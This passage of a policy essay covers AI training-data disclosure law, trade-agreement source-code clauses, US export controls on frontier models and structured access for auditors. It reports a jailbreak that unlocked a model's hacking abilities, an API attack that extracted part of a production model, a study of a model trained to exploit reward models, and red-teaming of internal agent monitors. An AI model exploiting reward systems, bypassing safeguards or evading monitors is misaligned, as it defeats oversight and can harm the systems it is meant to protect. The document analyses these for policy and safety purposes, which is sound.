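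xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. It called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, found the three judges sceptical of xAI at the hearing on 18 November 2026, where they cited the court's recent rulings in favour of disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so California could still enforce the law.

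The climate ruling suggests which disclosures the court may let California require. Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) explains that the judges let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but blocked it from requiring reports on supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks. A summary of the data a developer used is closer to a factual report on its own operations, which favours California.

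Anthropic and OpenAI have complied by publishing summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. This makes it harder to accept xAI's warning that the law could "gut the AI industry", though a fuller summary from xAI might still reveal something valuable about the company.

A company ordered to hand over its weights would have a much stronger case than xAI has over a summary, since closely guarded weights would normally count as a trade secret. The leading precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court treated a pesticide maker's test data as property. The Court held that the government owed compensation if it disclosed data it had promised to keep confidential, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure.

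Under this reasoning, if a US law forced developers to transfer existing models to other countries, the government would probably have to compensate the developers. A law that made disclosure to a regulator a condition of selling future models would be easier to defend, because developers would know the terms before they entered the market.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Foreign governments can also make disclosure a condition of entering their markets. For a country with many potential customers but no AI industry, this may be the strongest way to obtain technology. Some trade agreements include source-code clauses that prevent governments from setting this condition. Source code is the instructions that programmers write for a computer, and whoever can read it can usually see how a program works.

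Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) bars a government from demanding source code from another member's companies as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using their software. Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a trade pact of Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, sets the same rule for source code, but only for mass-market software. The USMCA clause also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

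These clauses restrict only the country that wants the technology. The United States could order US developers to share their models with Mexico without breaching Article 19.16, and a developer could share voluntarily. But Mexico could not require a US company to hand over source code in return for permission to sell in Mexico. A duty to share could therefore be compatible with the clauses if supplier countries accepted it, but recipient countries would have less leverage to obtain one.

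### The agreement between the United States and Malaysia

A broader version appears in Article 3.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade*, which the two governments signed in October 2025. It bars Malaysia from requiring US companies to transfer or give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. Malaysia also may not require them to buy, use or favour a particular technology. The provision places no matching restriction on the United States.

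The exceptions leave Malaysia some room. Article 3.4 does not:

- rule out terms on source code in contracts that companies negotiate commercially
- prevent a government from requiring access to software for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, where it needs that access to keep the infrastructure working, provided it guards against unauthorised disclosure
- prevent a government from requiring changes to source code so that software complies with the law
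- apply to government procurement
- prevent a regulator or court from obtaining source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", again with safeguards against disclosure
- apply to measures that protect the soundness of banks, payment systems and other financial services.

The exception for government procurement could matter most to a country that wants technology. Malaysia's health ministry would be a customer, so it could refuse to buy a medical model unless the supplier delivered the weights. The government could not demand this of every company that sold medical models to private hospitals. Public buyers in a small country may not spend enough to persuade a frontier developer to hand over its weights, although several ministries could buy together.

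Article 3.4 may never have bound Malaysia. The agreement was to enter into force 60 days after both governments confirmed they had completed their legal procedures, and Malaysia never ratified it, according to Stock in *Malaysia and the United States*. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that the president had no authority to impose the tariffs the agreement was meant to reduce. In March, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement null and void.

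Stock describes this as a formal exit, but RANE, a risk-analysis company, reported in March that neither side had produced a written notice of termination and that the agreement's legal status was unclear. Article 7.5 requires written notice, which takes effect after 180 days. The text is still good evidence of what the United States wants from such agreements. Malaysia also belongs to the CPTPP, and that pact's narrower clause still binds it towards Japanese and British companies, though not towards US ones.

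### Whether the clauses cover model weights

It is unclear whether a ban on demanding source code also covers weights. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, point out that the agreements generally leave "source code" undefined and that computer scientists have no settled definition. Some experts also call machine-learning models "code" because a computer can execute them. Under that definition, the bans might cover weights and perhaps even training data.

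The narrower reading seems more natural, because programmers write and read source code, while even the developer's engineers cannot read weights as instructions. The programs that train and run a model are source code in the ordinary sense. On this reading, a CPTPP government could demand a model's weights but not the software needed to use them, which might make the weights less useful. A tribunal could still adopt the broader reading, and a cautious government might choose not to demand the weights rather than risk a dispute.

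Article 3.4 of the US–Malaysia text covers weights more clearly, since weights and training recipes are surely "technology" or "other proprietary knowledge". The exception for regulators, however, mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. Read literally, the text would stop Malaysia from demanding weights as a condition of doing business, and it would not clearly let Malaysian regulators obtain them for an investigation. The drafters may not have intended this, since they copied the exception almost word for word from the USMCA, where the ban covers only source code and algorithms.

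### Whether they would block safety audits

Governments may want access to a model to check it before it goes on sale, rather than to copy it. Some checks need only black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs. Others need white-box access, which also lets the auditor see the weights and the activity inside the model. Auditors may also want to see the code and documentation. Jones and colleagues argue that greater access allows a more thorough assessment.

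A source-code clause would probably allow a government to require that every model pass a black-box test before it goes on sale, although Jones and colleagues warn that "source code" might include the software interfaces through which auditors send their questions. A rule that every developer must open its code before sale would be much harder to defend. It would make access a condition of sale, which the clauses forbid, and the USMCA exception is for a "specific" investigation or inspection. A government could reply that each inspection concerns one specific model, but that reading would let it inspect every product on the market, and the word "specific" would restrict very little.

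Jones and colleagues read the US clauses as allowing access only case by case. They consider the CPTPP even more restrictive, because its exception lets a government require changes to code but not demand access to it. A regulator could therefore order a company to fix a fault but would have no express right to inspect the code for faults. General exceptions for public morals, public order and health might help in serious cases, but scholars consider them too narrow to support routine audits.

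More recent agreements give regulators more scope to obtain source code. The digital trade agreement between the United Kingdom and Ukraine lets regulators, courts and "designated conformity assessment bodies" obtain it. These bodies check that products meet the rules, often before sale. The agreement does not define them, so it is unclear whether private auditing companies qualify. Trade unions and consumer groups would not qualify.

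Source-code clauses have already affected AI regulation. According to Jones and colleagues, the European Union scaled back parts of its AI Act during drafting to keep the law consistent with its trade agreements. In October 2023, the United States withdrew its support for such clauses because they might leave too little room to regulate AI. New Zealand also stopped negotiating them after the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that the CPTPP clause did not adequately address concerns about algorithmic bias. Two years after withdrawing its support, the United States put a broader clause into its agreement with Malaysia.

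Jones and colleagues found little evidence that the clauses protect companies from forced disclosure, partly because the governments best known for the practice have not signed such agreements. Companies can sue under ordinary trade-secret law, but to enforce the clauses they usually have to persuade their own government to start a dispute. The researchers would prefer to drop the clauses and strengthen the rules on trade secrets, or else to add a broad exception for regulation. Either change would let regulators examine a model before people relied on it, while companies could still keep their secrets from competitors.

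The newest multilateral text on digital trade has no source-code clause. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) sets out an agreement among a group of WTO members that includes China, the European Union, Japan and Malaysia but not the United States. Its section on openness covers customs duties on electronic transmissions, government data and access to the internet. The agreement does not require anyone to share AI technology, but it encourages support for developing countries on mutually agreed terms. It will enter into force after 45 acceptances, so for now it does not change the protection of source code.

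### Whether secrecy hides weak safety practice

Critics suspect that companies also use trade secrecy to avoid embarrassment. Jones and colleagues write that developers hesitate to open their models to auditors partly because a bad result, such as evidence of poor risk management, could damage their reputation. Companies with careless safety practices have more to fear from an audit than careful ones, but outsiders cannot tell them apart when both cite trade secrets.

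Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare xAI's lawsuit with earlier resistance to disclosure. Food manufacturers opposed nutrition labels for decades, and drug companies objected to the rules that followed thalidomide, a medicine that caused thousands of birth defects. Whitmer and Rashkovich also mention researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset, which was possible only because outsiders had access to the dataset. These examples support disclosing hazards more than disclosing production methods. Whitmer and Rashkovich liken AB 2013 to an ingredient label, which lists what a food contains but does not include the recipe.

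Secrecy about training data may also protect companies from lawsuits. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, as Wan and colleagues note, and a detailed list of sources could help other authors sue. Developers understandably want to avoid such claims, but hiding possible infringement is not the purpose of trade secret law.

Developers can answer that they already publish a good deal about safety. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to disclose tests of their models' abilities and risks. Some also share safety methods voluntarily or let outside evaluators see confidential material. However, Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence from a public assessment by the evaluator METR in November 2026, saying that the evidence could help other developers advance faster. Publishing every detail of a safety test could also show attackers where a model is weak.

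However, the published tests are hard to check. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for others to repeat their tests, and only some allowed outside evaluation before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has learnt to behave safely or has seen similar questions before.

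The risk of helping competitors or attackers is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to withhold information from a regulator that must keep it confidential. xAI's main complaint about AB 2013 is that rivals could read the summaries, a complaint that would not apply to a confidential report. A company that still feared leaks, or distrusted a foreign regulator whose government backs a competitor, could ask for stricter safeguards, such as inspection on its own premises. If it refused every form of inspection, outsiders would have more reason to suspect that it was protecting its reputation as well as its technology.

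## The case for restricting transfer on security grounds

Governments can also stop a developer from selling a model abroad. Supporters of this power argue that the developer earns money from every foreign customer, while the harm done by a hostile customer falls mostly on other people. The developer also knows less about its customers than an intelligence agency does. Its sales staff may mistake a front for a foreign army, known to the agency, for an ordinary software company.

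Supporters of restriction cite the ability to find software flaws as their main example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos, a model that it said had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Defenders can repair a flaw once they know about it, but attackers can use it to break in. Finding the flaw takes nearly the same work from the model in both cases, so a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one.

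Even a temporary restriction can help by giving defenders time to repair flaws. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws in hospital software, and its makers can repair 50 a week. Attackers who get the model on the first day have up to 20 weeks to exploit the flaws that remain, but if they get it 20 weeks later, the makers will have repaired them all. Axios' *Scoop* reported that a US official used similar reasoning in June 2026, saying that Anthropic's newest model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks.

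The argument assumes that attackers have no comparable tool. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery. This suggests that part of the ability was already widespread. It does not show that the small models are equally dangerous, because spotting a flaw that researchers have already found is easier than searching a whole operating system for new ones. A ban on foreign access also keeps the tool from foreign defenders, even though hospitals in Paris and Chicago often run the same software.

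### How US export control works

US export rules matter most for AI because US companies develop many of the leading models and design most of the advanced chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. They cover "dual-use" items, which have civilian and military uses.

BIS's control list gives each sensitive type of item a number and determines where exporters may send it without a licence. Advanced AI chips, for example, have the number 3A090. An exporter that needs a licence tells BIS what it wants to send, to whom and for what use, and the State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications. Officials apply a presumption of denial to some destinations and review applications case by case for others. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved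 certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence for these chips but had a better chance of getting one.

An item that is not on the list can still need a licence if the buyer or the intended use is dangerous. BIS can impose this requirement on a single company through a private notice called an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment going to China. BIS can issue a letter much more quickly than a new regulation, but the company's customers and competitors may not know what the letter requires or why.

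Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A developer in California would need the same licence to let a Brazilian engineer read controlled training code as to send the code to Brazil. The rule does not apply to US permanent residents.

Export controls do not cover published information. A developer needs no licence to post a model's weights online, where anyone, including a hostile army, can download them, but it might need one to send the same file privately to an allied country's health ministry. The exclusion protects free speech and scientific exchange, and controlling a file that anyone can download would achieve little. But it also means that export law can do almost nothing to restrict open-weight models.

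### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more computational operations, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains. A cluster of 30,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 96 days to perform that many.

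Such a threshold is easy to apply, because a developer knows how much computing it used to train a model even before anyone has tested what the model can do. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better training methods can produce the same abilities with less computing, and a small model that specialises in finding software flaws could do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. The rule also exempted published weights, and it controlled copies of a model but not the answers that foreign customers received through an interface.

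The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), argued that the rule would have burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". This complaint was mainly about the rule's limits on chips, which favoured a small group of close allies. BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In the meantime, the United States was not willing to enforce any listed control on model weights.

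### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter. It forbade Anthropic to give foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

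Anthropic responded that evening by shutting down both models worldwide, including for Americans. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online account may show an email address and a payment card but usually not a passport, so Anthropic could not tell a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. Other companies had also built the models into their own software, which passed on questions from people Anthropic could not identify.

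The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. On this account, a public product gave anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted defenders.

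Officials also said that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and had not taken their concerns seriously. They had intended Fable 5 to be the first test of a 2 June executive order, which asked developers to let the government test powerful models before release. A source close to Anthropic disputed their account, telling Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix a problem.

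Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set a fair and open procedure based on technical facts.

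The two sides disagree about how much the jailbreak unlocked, and Lutnick's letter included no technical details to settle this. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but outsiders can check its claim about Kimi K2.7 because anyone can download that model. If the claim is right, the order didn't keep this ability from anyone. The government had a better argument about future jailbreaks. Anthropic itself thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. By then it would be late to start negotiating about safeguards.

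Members of Congress from both parties questioned how the government had reached its decision. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo and three other members asked whether unrestricted models had the same ability and whether the Commerce Department had followed the legal procedure for controlling emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks. He acknowledged that the order had not gone through a review by other departments and said that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

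#### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it, but the restrictions on Fable 5 remained, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could vet its short list of users, whereas the safety of a public model depends on safeguards that hold against everyone.

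Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed with the approved US organisations while Anthropic discussed wider access with the government. According to Lutnick's letter, which The Indian Express (2026) quotes, Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and deal with them
- work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models
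- tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had already trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often.

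The order covered two models, but the commitments extend to future ones. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. That executive order is voluntary, but a developer that ignores it now risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

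#### Whether using a model is an export

Export law may not have allowed the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had said that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

The government could reply that foreign developers can use a model's answers to train an imitation, so access gradually gives away the technology. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of imitation would not make every answer an export. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including China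 and Russia, but the letter's ban covered people from every country. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the Commerce Department withdrew it.

The legal position would be clearer if a developer sent a model's weights abroad, because the weights are the technology and the usual export rules would probably apply. The dispute over Fable 5 therefore weakens the government's claim to control use through an interface more than its claim to stop a transfer of the model.

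### Earlier export controls

The closest Cold War precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which the United States and its West European allies set up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. Its members, eventually 17, agreed on common lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception.

CoCom slowed the Soviet Union's access to advanced computers and machine tools. Soviet engineers copied IBM's designs but remained years behind. Central planning also held them back, so nobody can say how much of the delay CoCom caused. Some companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom ended in 1994, after its members had lost their common adversary.

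Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. The members agree on control lists by consensus, but each government decides which exports to license, and none can veto another's sale. Wassenaar has helped make national lists more alike, but it is harder to show that it has slowed the spread of any particular technology. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the need for consensus has made the lists difficult to update, and some members have adopted matching controls outside the arrangement.

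In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls related to "intrusion software", which attackers use to break into computers. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign colleague the details of a flaw, and in 2017 the members exempted work on disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. Restricting models like Mythos raises the same problem, because a rule broad enough to stop attackers can also stop the people who repair software.

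US controls on encryption in the 1990s are the closest precedent for restricting software that anyone can copy. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export mass-market products only with short keys, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995, the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key from Netscape's web browser in about eight days, using computers at his workplace.

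US export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which helped intelligence agencies read foreign messages. But they could not contain the underlying mathematics, which was public. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, exported them legally and scanned the pages abroad. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. US companies were losing sales, and online shops needed secure payments. A federal appeals panel had also ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, although the court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed most of the controls in January 2000. Some weak "export-grade" encryption stayed in software for years, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use it to break into supposedly secure connections.

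The weights of a frontier AI model are as easy to copy as the encryption software, but few organisations can train a comparable model, just as few could build the machine tools. An export control could therefore delay a rival for longer than the encryption controls did, if the weights stay secret and nobody publishes an equally capable model. If open-weight models are about four months behind frontier models, as Tom's Hardware reported, the delay may not be much longer than that. Even four months could help defenders who use the time to repair their systems.

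### New controls on chips and remote computing

Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. The main US rule since July 2026 covers chips. BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November as a way to stop companies from getting around the restrictions by using chips in other countries' data centres, and it took effect on 19 November.

A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips might previously have rented them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. Exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The limit is roughly the power of 760 NVIDIA H100 chips, introduced in 2022. If a data centre's operator cannot or will not identify its customers, BIS presumes that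 the exporter knew about the forbidden use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain recipients, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on weights. The US control list therefore has no entry for AI weights, although BIS can still send a letter to a particular developer.

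In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale considers the new rule a change of policy, because BIS used to say that providing computing power as a service was not an export. The firm also questions whether BIS has the power to impose all of the rule, since Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS supported that would have extended its authority to remote access. The case for restriction would be stronger if Congress settled this, since data centres and foreign governments could then plan around a stable law.

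### What allies lost

The June order treated allies and adversaries alike. British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools they had built into their work. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government asked the White House for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the ban, arguing that it hampered people who find and repair flaws.

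The European Union lost access to Mythos before it had begun to use it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, less than two weeks before the order, that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would join the organisations testing Mythos. On 1 July, the European Commission said that the invitation had still not led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Techzine reported that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also left the UK's AI Security Institute out of the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

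These losses may also weaken US security. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes reduces the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. If a British tester finds a jailbreak first, for example, US users benefit from the warning. Advocates of restriction can answer that each additional tester adds a risk of leaks. That risk is a reason to vet foreign institutes and secure their access, but it is a weak argument for excluding a close ally's testers while admitting large US companies.

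### The offer of complete American systems

Most supporters of restriction would still sell partner countries complete American AI systems. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program, which asks groups of companies to propose packages for foreign buyers. A package includes chips and data centres, data systems, models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help.

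A health ministry that bought such a package could have a medical service running much sooner than if it tried to develop its own model. It would still depend on American suppliers, which is part of the attraction for the United States. American companies earn money, partner countries have less reason to buy Chinese systems, and the United States can still stop supplying a partner that helps an adversary.

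After June 2026, a buyer has to consider that the United States may also cut off a partner that has done nothing wrong. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk when critical services depend on one provider. Britain already had a £500 million fund for its own AI developers, and the ban gave it a new reason to spend the money. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*) that governments would work with US suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere benefits from this view because it sells AI to governments that want alternatives, but Britain's request for an exemption shows that the worry is real.

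Allies cannot replace US models quickly. Britain's whole fund would not pay for one of the largest training runs of 2027, by Cottier and colleagues' estimate. In the next few years, a cautious government is more likely to keep an open-weight model in reserve than to train its own, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Repeated cut-offs could therefore help China, the competitor that the export programme is meant to keep out.

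The United States could make its offer more credible by exempting named public bodies in allied countries, or by agreeing on the rules with allies in advance. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls. A promise of 90 days' notice before any cut-off would also help buyers, but it would limit the government in the emergencies for which it wants the power. In June, according to the source close to Anthropic, the government wanted Fable 5 offline in 90 minutes.

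## The case for controlled access in place of transfer

Supporters of controlled access, also called structured access, argue that governments can achieve most of what they want from AI without receiving a copy of a model. A clinic, for example, needs a model's answers but has no use for the training recipe. A regulator who suspects that a model could help someone make a weapon may be able to get a reliable answer without owning the weights.

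Shevlane (2022) made the original argument in *Structured Access*, proposing that developers let people interact with a system at arm's length instead of publishing it. The developer would limit what users could do and stop them from getting round the limits by altering the system or working out how it was built. Shevlane thought this worked best through a cloud service, because a developer has much less control over software on someone else's computer.

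*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors learn too little through an ordinary interface. An auditor who can only ask a model questions may miss a fault that none of the questions trigger, and often cannot tell why the model gave a particular answer. But Casper and colleagues also point out that auditors can examine a model's weights on the developer's own machines, so deeper access does not require transferring the model.

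### From black-box to white-box access

There are several steps between black-box and white-box access. Evaluators may also ask for the company's records, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access.

| Access | What an evaluator can find | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers through the public interface | Harmful answers, ways round the safeguards, test scores | Little more than any customer sees |
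| The same, with safeguards off or the model's raw reasoning visible | What the model could do if its safeguards failed, and signs of deception in its reasoning | Dangerous answers, and reasoning that a rival could use for distillation |
| Probabilities of different answers, or some internal activity | How close the model came to answering differently | Clues to the model's size and structure |
| Further training through an interface | Whether a little extra training removes safeguards or brings out hidden abilities | A modified and possibly dangerous model, though the weights stay with the developer |
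| Weights and all internal activity | Hidden behaviour that ordinary questions do not trigger | The whole model, if the evaluator can copy the weights |
| Training data, code, internal test results and staff interviews | Why the model behaves as it does, and whether the company's public claims match its records | Know-how |

Black-box testing exposes so little that even competitors allow it. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models.

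The probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can reveal details of its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used only the public interface to recover one complete layer from each of two older OpenAI models for less than $20. One layer is far from a whole model, but it revealed each model's hidden dimension, a measure of its width that OpenAI had not published. A developer therefore has good reason to give these probabilities to a vetted evaluator but withhold them from the public.

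Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because if the questions pass through the developer's servers, the developer could train its next model to answer them well. An evaluator who wants to reuse the questions may need the developer to promise not to keep them.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) suggests that deeper access can matter a great deal when auditing a model. The researchers trained a model to produce answers that the automated scoring systems used in training would rate highly, even if that meant exploiting those systems' mistakes. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model through an interface, failed. The experiment had only four teams, and it does not separate the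 value of the weights from that of the data.

Some faults are outside the model. According to the publications list of METR, a non-profit evaluator, one of its employees spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with Redwood Research, also found several. An evaluator using the public interface could not have tested these systems, because the companies run them internally.

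### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A larger evaluation in 2026 shows what a company and an outside evaluator have to agree on when the evaluator examines the company's records. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If the speed-up is large, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards.

The scope of an evaluation should be settled first. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, but a company that can narrow the scope during an evaluation can also avoid an awkward answer.

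Vetting covers both conflicts of interest and security. METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Even so, a small organisation that knows the secrets of several developers is an attractive target.

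METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the agreement allowed Anthropic to redact any non-public information from what METR published. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. When evaluators work on a developer's premises and computers, the files stay in one place, and the developer can log who opens them. The log helps trace a leak, but managers can also use it to see which suspicions the evaluators are pursuing. Interviews raise the same problem, and METR has since proposed that developers let evaluators speak to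 staff in private.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

#### The redactions

Anthropic itself reviewed the report for secrets and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, these included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

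Nobody outside Anthropic could overrule a redaction. METR was free to criticise the redactions, but it noted that doing so might affect its future access to companies.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which he argued that the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, since estimates of which algorithms bring the most progress are close to pure know-how. But the commercial and safety reasons justify the same redactions, so outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

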